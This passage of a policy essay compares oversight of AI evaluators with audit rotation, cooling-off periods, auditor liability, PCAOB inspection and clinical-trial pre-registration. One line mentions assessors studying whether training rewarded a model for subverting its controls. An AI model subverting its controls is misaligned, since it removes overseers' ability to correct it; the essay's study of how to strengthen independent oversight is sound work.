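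Enron shows that rotating audit firms can have a different effect from rotating partners. Andersen had audited Enron since 1985, so a ten-year limit on firms would have forced Enron to replace it by 1995, before Chewco existed. But a five-year limit on partners would have let David Duncan, who had led the audit since 1997, stay until after the bankruptcy.

The main objection to rotation is that a new auditor understands the client less well. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud at US companies was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's tenure, and no more likely after a long one. Most of those companies had changed auditors by choice, though, and a company that plans to cheat may prefer a new auditor. Changing firms is also expensive. Nearly all the large accounting firms that the US Government Accountability Office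 surveyed in 2003 estimated that a first-year audit under compulsory rotation would cost at least 20% more than later ones, though they had an obvious interest in a high figure.

### Firm rotation in Italy

Since 1975, Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically. For about three decades, a firm served a three-year term that the company could renew twice, so no firm stayed longer than nine years.

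*Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that when companies were forced to change auditors, the outgoing firm charged about 7% more than normal in its final year and did not appear to cut its effort. The incoming firm worked about 17% more hours than normal in its first year and charged about 16% less, then more than made up the discount through higher fees later. Accounting measures suggested that reported profits were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later years.

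*Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) compared the three terms and found that companies' accounts were more cautious in the auditor's last permitted term, recognising bad news sooner. Together, the two studies suggest that Italian auditors did their best work when they knew the client well and could not be reappointed. Neither study can show that rotation made Italian audits better overall, because the rule applied to every listed company.

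Rotation did not prevent the fraud at Parmalat, an Italian dairy group. Deloitte replaced Grant Thornton as the group's main auditor in 1999, as the law required, but Grant Thornton kept the audits of some subsidiaries. One of them, Bonlat in the Cayman Islands, claimed to have €3.95 billion in an account at Bank of America. In December 2003 the bank said that no such account existed. Deloitte had not looked hard enough at the subsidiaries that Grant Thornton still audited.

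### Partner rotation in China and the United States

Changing the lead partner is much cheaper than changing the firm, because the firm keeps its files and most of its team. Chinese rules also limit signing partners to five years. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used confidential Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make companies enter before they publish their accounts. Adjustments were significantly more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The increase in the last year is good evidence that partners correct more when they know a colleague will take over. Adjustments are also a direct record of the auditor's work, whereas the Italian studies had to infer audit quality from the finished accounts.

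*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) found much less in the United States, using PCAOB data on listed companies from 2008 to 2014. Audit quality did not decline over a partner's five years, and a new partner did little to improve it. Hours fell and fees rose during the partner's term. The study cannot show how partners would behave in a tenth year, because the law does not let them stay that long. The absence of a decline could mean that the rule is unnecessary or that it removes partners before quality falls.

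### The PCAOB's retreat

In August 2011 the PCAOB asked for comments on whether US companies should also have to change audit firms. The auditors of the 100 largest companies had held the job for 28 years on average. The PCAOB's chairman, James Doty, was worried because inspectors kept finding auditors who had accepted managers' explanations too readily. But the board acknowledged that it had found no correlation in its early analysis between an auditor's tenure and the number of faults inspectors reported.

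The PCAOB received more than 600 letters on mandatory audit firm rotation, most of them opposed. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring it. The bill never became law, but the evidence for rotation was too weak to overcome the opposition, and early in 2014 the board's chairman, James Doty, said it had no active project on the subject.

The IPCC replaces its experts more thoroughly than any audit rule requires. Of the 721 it chose for its sixth assessment, 53% had never worked on an IPCC report, and the rest brought experience of the process. The IPCC could replace so many because it had 2,858 nominees to choose from.

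### People who change sides

Section 206's one-year cooling-off period would hardly have affected Richard Causey. He worked on Enron's audit at Andersen, joined Enron in 1991, became its chief accounting officer several years later and pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2005. The rule mainly stops an auditor from negotiating a job with a client during one audit and supervising the next one as the client's employee.

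Embedded evaluators resemble bank examiners more than they resemble auditors, since some examiners work inside large banks all year. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic makes this comparison itself. In 2002 the federal official who had led the supervision of Riggs Bank in Washington took a senior job at the bank. Senate investigators reported in 2004 that he had earlier advised against formal action over its weak money-laundering controls and seemed to have become an advocate for the bank. Congress then barred senior examiners from working for a bank within a year of supervising it.

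Drug reviewers also move to industry. *Future jobs of US Food and Drug Administration's hematology-oncology medical reviewers* (Bien and Prasad, 2016) traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked for or advised drug companies. The study did not test whether they had been lenient before they left. US law does not forbid such moves, but federal officials commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating a job.

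### The same few evaluators

METR tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release in early 2023, when it was part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. A ten-year limit like the EU's would let it keep working with both companies until 2033. Long tenure is therefore less of a problem than the amount of work one organisation does. By November 2026 METR had agreed to work inside both companies and had reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports.

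Both of those METR reviews of Anthropic were critical, so they do not suggest that familiarity has made METR lenient. Experience also helped METR, which rejected Anthropic's staff survey in May partly because of its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. But those reviewers did not share an office with the people they were judging. Reuters reported that six METR staff now have company hardware and desks at Anthropic. They will get to know its researchers much faster than an auditor who visits for a few weeks a year.

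The proposal to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time would make this worse. Evaluators would have one company to study, one set of colleagues and one source of future access, and they would lose the chance to notice that a practice treated as normal at one company is unusual elsewhere. The proposal is meant to prevent leaks. According to Clubic, Anthropic already withholds its models' architecture from METR's embedded team because evaluators may also work for other companies.

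Internal information barriers are a better answer. A February post by METR (2026) on confidential information describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information siloed within the organisation. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. These barriers also stop METR's staff from comparing what they learn, so a few senior people should have access to both sides.

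### Job offers and former employers

AEF-1's question about employment covers only jobs that staff hold during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal PNAS, which treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

The most serious conflict of interest arose when a member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic while METR was assessing the company. The assessment's answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate. METR disclosed the offer anyway, in line with its stated policy of mitigating conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest. Another evaluator could have completed the same checklist truthfully without mentioning the offer. A federal drug reviewer with such an offer would have had to leave the project.

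Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR. METR credits him with work on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which reviewed OpenAI among other companies. Bak-Coleman found no mention of Cunningham's earlier job in the report's AEF-1 checklist, which did not require it. Cunningham had announced the move on his website, but a reader of the report would have had to find that out separately.

Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI listed him as a contributor to its safety document for the model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on how models, including GPT-4o, respond to users with mental health problems. This is the weakest of the three cases because the consulting was on a different subject and Hewitt lists it on his website, so a line of disclosure would be enough.

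*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes part of Apollo Research's internal policy. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company, but the published part of the policy does not mention past or future jobs. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit roles.

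A developer could also buy the evaluator. The Information reported, according to Mowshowitz, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, and that Goodfire declined. Rules about individual staff would not cover such an offer, which is far larger than any assessment fee. An evaluator should have to disclose takeover talks with a company it assesses, and stop the assessment while the talks continue.

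### What a small field can adopt now

Evaluators could adopt cooling-off rules immediately. Anyone discussing a job with a developer should leave the assessment of that developer when the talks begin. Anyone who has worked for a developer should stay off its assessments for a year. They should also disclose the job for four years, as PNAS authors do. Under these rules, Cunningham could have worked on the Anthropic, Google and Meta parts of the *Frontier Risk Report* and told his colleagues where to look when assessing OpenAI.

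Evaluators barred from examining a former employer for one year could still examine several other developers. The usual objection to cooling-off periods is that the field cannot spare the people. A commentary in Fortune (2026) noted that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, so evaluators will have to recruit from them. That is a good reason not to exclude former employees from evaluation altogether, but a poor reason to reject this narrower restriction.

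If AI testing copied section 206, METR would have to stop evaluating Anthropic for a year whenever Anthropic hired someone from the evaluation team. Losing an auditor hurts an accounting client, which must have one, but an AI developer might be glad to lose a strict evaluator and could do so by making one generous job offer. Developers should therefore agree not to hire anyone who has assessed them within the past year. Californian courts are often hostile to contracts that limit where people may work, so a law like the one for bank examiners would be safer than an agreement.

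A limit on how long one person can lead an assessment would also be easy to adopt. METR's embedded team began work in October, so a promise to replace its leader after three years would require no change until 2029. Three years is shorter than an audit partner's term because the contact is daily. The larger problem is the team's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners with "rotating staff", while the team at Anthropic has six people. Successors would need to overlap with the people they replace, and a team that small has little time for training.

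Developers must not control changes of team leader. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Each change of leader would then let the company refuse someone difficult, much as Enron's complaints preceded the removal of Carl Bass. A failed background check is a fair reason to reject someone, but the evaluator should publish the number of rejections. The Italian results also point towards a fixed term that the company can neither shorten nor renew. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are too short for familiarity to be a danger, but Apollo will need another invitation soon after it has learned how the company works.

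Rotating whole evaluation organisations would do more harm than good for now. Few evaluators could replace METR at Anthropic, and a replacement might take most of its first year to learn what METR already knows, while the models kept changing. Since developers still choose their evaluators, a compulsory change would also let them drop a critic without having to explain why.

### Several evaluators at once

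Instead of rotating evaluators, a developer could admit several at the same time. A second evaluator can look with fresh eyes, and each one has to expect that the other may find what it missed. Neither has to leave, so the developer doesn't lose evaluators who already know its systems. The EU accepts a version of this argument in financial auditing, where it allows companies to keep their auditors for up to 24 years if two firms audit them jointly.

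That works only if the evaluators examine the same thing. OpenAI gave its four assessors largely separate tasks. The closest overlap is between METR and Apollo, which might both study whether training rewarded a model for subverting its controls. Otherwise, if one evaluator misses something within its own scope, the others will probably never see the evidence. OpenAI and its assessors could fix this by giving two of them the same question and records, and having each write its answer before reading the other's. Both answers should then be published, even if they disagree.

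Evaluators also need some distance from one another. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Shared advisers, like shared donors, make two organisations more likely to agree, though there is nothing improper about such ties in a young field.

Rotating between evaluators with similar ties would do little to reassure readers who distrust all of them. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) objects to METR because of its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, and because Amodei used to share a house with the man who led the organisation METR grew out of. A cooling-off period would not end a friendship or change anyone's convictions. Replacing METR with Apollo would not satisfy this critic either,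 but a second opinion from an evaluator with no ties to effective altruism might.

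## Liability for testers and inspection of their work

Rules on tenure and job moves make testers less likely to go easy on a company, but they offer no remedy when testers do so anyway. In financial auditing, investors who lose money can sue the auditor, and PCAOB inspectors read audit files to find poor work before it causes losses. AI evaluators have no such inspector, and it is far from clear who could sue them.

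### Suing an auditor

Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 gives investors their strongest legal claim against auditors. A company that sells new shares to the public must file a registration statement with audited accounts. If those accounts contain a material error, people who bought the shares can sue the auditor, the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. They usually do not have to prove that they read the accounts or that the auditor was dishonest or careless. The auditor's main defence is to prove that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts were right.

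Investors who buy existing shares on the stock exchange mostly have to use Rule 10b-5, a general ban on fraud in share dealing that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942, and they must prove much more. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder*, the president of a small Chicago brokerage had stolen customers' money for years while forbidding anyone else to open his mail. The customers sued the brokerage's auditor, arguing that a careful auditor would have discovered the rule about the mail and asked why it existed. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that investors had to show an intent to deceive, not just carelessness. Lower courts have since accepted extreme recklessness too.

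In 1994, in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver*, the US Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that investors could not use the federal ban on securities fraud to sue people who helped with a fraud. Investors can therefore sue an auditor over its own opinion, but not for helping a client design a misleading deal. A year later, Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act over President Clinton's veto. The act let the SEC pursue the helpers but made private suits harder. Investors must now present facts that strongly suggest fraudulent intent before they can demand the auditor's files, which usually contain the evidence of intent. An auditor that did not knowingly break the law also generally pays only its own share of the losses. Previously, an auditor that bore 5% of the blame could owe everything if its client was bankrupt.

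Supporters of the Act complained, with some reason, that lawyers sued whenever a share price fell and collected settlements from firms that wanted to avoid a trial. But auditors may also have become less willing to give bad news after the Act passed. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) compared companies that went bankrupt before and after the Act and found that auditors were less likely to have warned investors about the later failures. Other things changed in those years, but the result fits the theory that auditors warn partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

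### The end of Arthur Andersen

On 12 October 2001, as Enron's troubles grew, Andersen lawyer Nancy Temple reminded the Houston office of the firm's policy on keeping and discarding documents. On 23 October David Duncan, who by then knew that the SEC was asking Enron questions, told his team to follow the policy. They shredded paper and deleted emails in large quantities until 9 November, the day after the firm received the SEC's subpoena.

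In March 2002 the Justice Department indicted Andersen as a firm for obstruction. Nine months earlier, Andersen had settled with the SEC over its audits of the rubbish-collection company Waste Management and promised not to break securities law again. Some clients left before the indictment, and hundreds of its roughly 2,300 listed US clients had gone by the time a jury convicted it in June. Jurors said afterwards that Temple's advice to Duncan to change a memo had influenced them more than the shredding. The SEC does not let convicted felons audit listed companies, so Andersen agreed to stop auditing them by the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had never worked on Enron.

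The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in May 2005 because the trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict even if the firm's staff honestly believed they were acting lawfully. By then the firm had about 200 employees. Enron's investors recovered about $7.2 billion, nearly all of it from banks, because Andersen had little left to pay with.

The collapse left four firms able to audit the largest companies, and a company often cannot choose freely among all four because some already do consulting work for it. In 2005, prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise of reform from KPMG, which had sold illegal tax shelters, instead of indicting the firm. The government clearly did not want to lose another large auditor, so the remaining firms feared indictment less.

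In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its Wirecard audits and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other important clients. A ban on new business penalizes a firm without forcing its existing clients to find another auditor. After Wirecard, Germany also raised the cap on liability for ordinary negligence in audits of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million, which is still far below the €1.9 billion missing at Wirecard.

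### How the PCAOB inspects

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose most audits for their risks, such as a recent merger or assets that are hard to value, and some at random, and the firm has no say in the selection. They concentrate on the hardest parts of each audit, read the working papers and question the team.

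The most serious deficiency is an opinion that the auditor signed without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still be right. Inspectors found such deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms the rates were 26% and 20%. These figures overstate how often audits in general fall short, because inspectors focus on audits likely to have problems, but they are still embarrassing. The PCAOB publishes these findings without naming the client. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems.

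DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that after inspectors criticised firms' work on clients' internal controls, the firms reported more failures of those controls. The increase was mainly among clients whose accounts were wrong, so the auditors were not just adding warnings everywhere. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed inspections with those in countries that then did not, such as China. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that clients might fail and reported more weak controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began.

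Inspection also seems to make investors trust company accounts more, even if they have never seen an inspection file. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices responded more strongly to surprises in reported profits after the PCAOB began inspecting the auditors.

The costs fell heavily on small firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small auditors that stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left were on average worse than those that stayed, so investors probably lost little. Losing many evaluators would be a bigger problem for AI testing because it has so few.

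### The leaked inspection lists

KPMG had a poor inspection record in the mid-2010s. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, and he brought confidential lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. People still at the PCAOB later leaked more to the firm. KPMG partners used the information to review and improve files before the inspectors arrived. A KPMG partner reported the leak in 2017, and the firm told the regulators and dismissed those involved. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million over this and over staff cheating on training exams.

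Inspection depends on firms not knowing which files the inspectors will open. A firm that knows can improve those files and neglect the others, and investors then can't use the deficiency rate to judge the rest. The leak also shows the danger of drawing inspectors and auditors from the same small group, because they will often have friends and job prospects on the other side.

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that it did not belong in a budget bill. The SEC's chairman then asked for the resignation of the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, who left in July. In January 2026 the SEC named a new PCAOB chairman and three new members, and approved a smaller PCAOB budget for the year. The inspections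 continued, but an agency that controls an inspector's budget and leadership can weaken it quickly without any change in the law.

### Barring the individual

The FDA can bar a doctor who runs clinical trials from receiving experimental drugs if the doctor repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules or submits false data. The agency first sends the doctor its allegations in writing. The doctor can answer in writing or at a meeting, and then ask for a hearing. If the FDA disqualifies the doctor, it publishes the doctor's name and reconsiders any application that relied on the doctor's data.

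Anne Kirkman Campbell, an Alabama doctor, enrolled more than 400 patients in a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek and invented much of the data. She went to prison for fraud, and the other doctors in the trial did not lose their livelihoods. Punishing the individual in this way would suit AI testing better than penalising a whole organisation. If one METR researcher falsified a result, the public would lose a great deal if METR had to close.

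### Who could sue an AI evaluator

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model is safe enough, and the model then helps someone attack a hospital. Whether someone harmed by the attack could sue the evaluator would depend on what they lost and what the evaluator had promised.

Investors may have the clearest route to suing a tester. Section 11 covers any expert whose profession lends authority to a report, if the company uses the report in its registration statement and names the expert with their consent. If an evaluator let Anthropic or OpenAI quote its reassuring conclusion in the registration statement for the company's planned share sale, the evaluator could face the same kind of suit as an auditor.

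An evaluator could avoid this liability by refusing consent to be quoted, as the credit-rating agencies did in July 2010. Congress had just removed their exemption from section 11, so they would not let issuers of asset-backed bonds quote their ratings, although SEC rules required those issuers to include them. The market for the bonds froze, and within days the SEC's staff agreed not to enforce the requirement. The agencies had this power because there were few of them and the market needed their ratings. There are few AI evaluators too, but no rule requires developers to include their conclusions, so a refusal would leave investors with less information.

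Outside securities law, courts treat lost money and physical injury differently. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court decided that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Outsiders can sue over a careless statement only if the auditor meant them to rely on it. But in 1969 a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had put its seal of approval on them. A patient injured in the attack on the hospital would probably rely on cases like hers, and would still have to connect the injury to the evaluator's mistake. METR's narrow wording would help its defense, because it reported on whether models speed up research and did not promise that they cannot break into hospitals.

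Victims tend to turn to the tester when the manufacturer cannot pay. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and collapsed in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company paid by PIP, had certified PIP's quality system for years. Women sued TÜV, which said that PIP had deceived it too. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV had been negligent. Damages in a similar case would close an AI evaluator with a few dozen staff without compensating many victims.

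### Retaliation and safe harbours

An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be too reassuring, and without liability it risks little by doing so. But evaluators are more worried about developers suing them. The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter calling for "reasonable protections against retaliatory litigation".

This fear has some basis. In 2023 Elon Musk's social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hateful posts there. X claimed that the group had broken its terms of service in collecting the data, not that the reports were false, and sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. An embedded evaluator would be in a weaker position, because a developer could more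 easily find a plausible breach of the detailed confidentiality agreement that the evaluator had signed.

Evaluators' requests for protection from developers' lawsuits are compatible with outsiders' requests for the right to sue evaluators, but putting both into law would skew evaluators' incentives. If anyone could sue an evaluator for false reassurance but nobody could sue it for a false alarm, its safest course would be to always raise the alarm. People who think AI risk is overstated would then be right to discount its warnings.

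A safe harbour tied to professional standards could deal with both. It would protect an evaluator from suits over its conclusions, whether reassuring or alarming, if the evaluator followed a recognised standard, disclosed its conflicts of interest and the gaps in its evidence, and kept its records. The evaluator would lose that protection if it lied or departed materially from the standard. Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing, conditional on following established best practice, and want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable.

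An evaluator could meet AEF-1's conditions on independence and access and still make little effort to elicit a model's capabilities, so a safe harbour would also need rules on test quality, which the field has barely begun to write. If evaluators write those rules, they will be deciding how careful they have to be, as American accountants did when they wrote their own auditing standards, until Congress gave the job to the PCAOB after Enron.

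Courts have refused to treat compliance with professional standards as a complete defence for auditors. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), three auditors charged with fraud called eight leading accountants, who testified that the disclosures met professional standards. The appeal court held that this testimony was persuasive but not conclusive evidence of good faith, and upheld the convictions. A safe harbour for evaluators should have the same limit, because a standard cannot anticipate every way to mislead a reader.

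### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors, the state's term for outside examiners of AI systems. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said the industry could not be left to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The table sets out the final texts, from GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

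| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Auditors that ask the state to designate them as "independent verification organizations" | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law |
| Compulsory | No | Yes, from 1 January 2029 |
| Main duties | Show expertise; manage conflicts of interest; accept no payment that depends on results; report yearly on methods and changes in funding | Register; give the client a signed report that lists gaps in evidence and access; keep supporting documents for ten years |
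| Penalties | Suspension or loss of the designation | Removal from the registry; referral to the Attorney General |

Newsom brought the preparations forward with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the registry by 1 December 2027.

AB 1405 defines an audit narrowly. The definition would probably cover a check on whether Anthropic follows the safety framework that state law makes it publish, but probably not METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. An auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work, and its staff may not seek or negotiate a job with the client during the audit. People who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the client must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version would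 also have kept auditors from joining the client for 12 months after an audit, but the legislature dropped that rule.

AB 1405 lets the agency investigate reported misconduct but does not provide for regular inspections. Outsiders will seldom complain, because the law requires the auditor to send its report only to the client. The auditor's staff are better placed to complain, and the law protects them from retaliation if they do. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from many of the law's rules on independence and reports, and the state accountancy board handles complaints about them.

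SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verification organisation, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make anyone liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the meaning of this unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. An audit could also count against the developer, because a report listing a weakness would show that the developer knew about it. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents in November, the same week as the state's later recommendations, and such a report would matter in a case of that kind.

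The final wording is much better than an early draft, which gave civil immunity for harm from AI that a state-designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Developers would have had a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and injured people would have borne the losses from its mistakes. A clean audit opinion gives no such immunity to a company that publishes false accounts.

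Proposals that California Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November would go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for state standards and compulsory independent verification during training, development and deployment. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would license verification organisations, revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise, and consider assigning the organisations to developers itself. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Newsom's proposals are recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills until December.

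### An inspector for evaluators

The power to revoke licences is of little use unless someone inspects the work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. They also propose tiered accreditation with endorsements for specialities, so that a biosecurity laboratory could qualify to run biological tests without showing that it could investigate deception. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the paper's 48 authors, so some of the people the nonprofit would inspect helped design it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would combine accreditation with funding.

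If one body both inspected and paid evaluators, it would have the same influence over them that developers have now, since an evaluator would hesitate to criticise it. Giving the two jobs to separate bodies would be safer. The inspector would also need its own money, perhaps from a fee on developers. The PCAOB charges listed companies such a fee, but the SEC controls its budget. An AI inspector would be just as exposed if a hostile official could cut its funds.

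Inspection would have to start small. Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028, and only a few organisations can now do them well. If accreditation required two years and a large legal department, the only organisations left would probably be the big accounting and consulting firms, which also sell other services to AI companies. With so few assessments a year, an inspector could examine every important one, so there would be no secret list of assessments chosen for inspection that could leak.

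### What an inspector could repeat

PCAOB inspectors seldom redo an audit. They rely on a rule that the working papers must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the team did and why. An inspector of AI evaluators could often rerun the test, if everything needed to run it still existed.

| Part of the evaluation | Can an inspector repeat it? | What someone must have kept |
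|---|---|---|
| Scoring the model's answers | Yes, almost exactly | Full transcripts and scoring rules |
| Running the test | Yes, with some random variation | The same version of the model, with its tools, instructions and settings |
| Elicitation | Partly; a stronger attempt may get more out of the model | A record of the methods tried and the time spent |
| Calculating an estimate | Yes, and under other assumptions | Data and code, including anything redacted |
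| Choosing which company records to read | Yes, if the inspector can search them | The company's logs |
| Interviewing staff | No | Notes |
| Watching a training run | No | Logs and saved checkpoints |

A repeated test can give a different answer even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. An evaluator that runs the task 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no successes (0.98^50). If an inspector then runs it another 50 times, there is about a 46% chance that only one of the two sees any successes. Such a disagreement would be weak evidence of careless work. The inspector should ask whether 50 attempts were enough to support the conclusion, and whether the evaluator told readers that seeing no successes was still consistent with a true success rate of several per cent.

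METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models would be a good candidate for inspection because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence behind it. An inspector could not repeat the interviews, but could see the redacted evidence, repeat the calculations under other assumptions and report whether METR's assumptions were reasonable.

Some of the material inspectors need belongs to the developer. California's ten-year rule covers the auditor's documents but does not require the developer to keep the model. Even the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model, and an inspector who arrived a year later would have had only the transcripts. Developers should have to keep a copy of any model an evaluator has assessed, and keep it for at least as long as the evaluator must keep its files. Storing the weights is cheap, although each stored copy could be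 stolen.

An AI inspector would also have to look for exaggerated risks, a fault that PCAOB inspectors rarely pursue. They mostly look for missing evidence behind a clean opinion, which is the fault that worries investors. An alarming AI test can be fully documented and still mislead if the evaluator gave the model unusual permissions, or ran a thousand attempts and described only the worst. The inspector should therefore choose alarming reports as often as reassuring ones and check whether the published description shows readers how artificial the test was. This would give people who suspect evaluators of exaggeration a check on it, which lawsuits over false reassurance could not provide.

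## Pre-registration and complete reporting of results

An inspector who reads a tester's files afterwards can miss the most important choices, because the tester may have made them after seeing the results. A researcher who sees the data first can choose which measure to report, how to analyse it and whether to publish at all. The published results can then mislead even if each choice is reasonable and every number is true. Medicine's remedy is for researchers to pre-register their plans and report the results whatever they are.

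### How chance produces a good result

Researchers usually call a difference between two groups statistically significant if a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Half of these false positives favour the drug, so a company that tests a useless drug on one outcome has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour. If it measures *k* unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975^*k*.

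| Outcomes measured | Chance of at least one significant difference | Chance of at least one that favours the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |

Real outcomes overlap (patients who sleep better also tend to feel better), so the chance rises more slowly than the table suggests. But the company can also choose to compare the groups after six weeks or after eight, leave out patients who dropped out, or look only at the most severe cases. A reader who sees one significant outcome in a journal cannot tell how many others the company tried.

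In the 1990s, the company that became GlaxoSmithKline tested the antidepressant paroxetine on 275 depressed teenagers in a trial known as Study 329. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical Trials and Drug Promotion*, reconstructed what happened from documents released in lawsuits. The trial's plan named two primary and six secondary outcomes, and paroxetine did not beat the placebo on any of them. The investigators also tested at least 19 other outcomes. The drug did better on four of these, all overlapping measures of depression, and the 2001 article reporting the trial based its favourable conclusion on those four. With 27 unrelated outcomes, an ineffective drug would show at least one favourable result about half the time.

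In 2003 British regulators told doctors not to prescribe paroxetine to depressed patients under 18, because GlaxoSmithKline's trials showed no benefit and more suicidal behaviour. A year later New York's attorney general sued the company for hiding unfavourable trials in children. It settled for $2.5 million and promised to publish summaries of its trials.

### From registry to law

A 1997 US law had already required a public register of trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Each entry gives a trial's purpose and design, who may take part, and the primary and secondary outcomes. At first, many sponsors did not register their trials.

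The editors of the leading medical journals had already refused to publish trials whose sponsors controlled the data. In September 2004 they announced that they would publish only trials registered before the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling from July 2005. Registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005.

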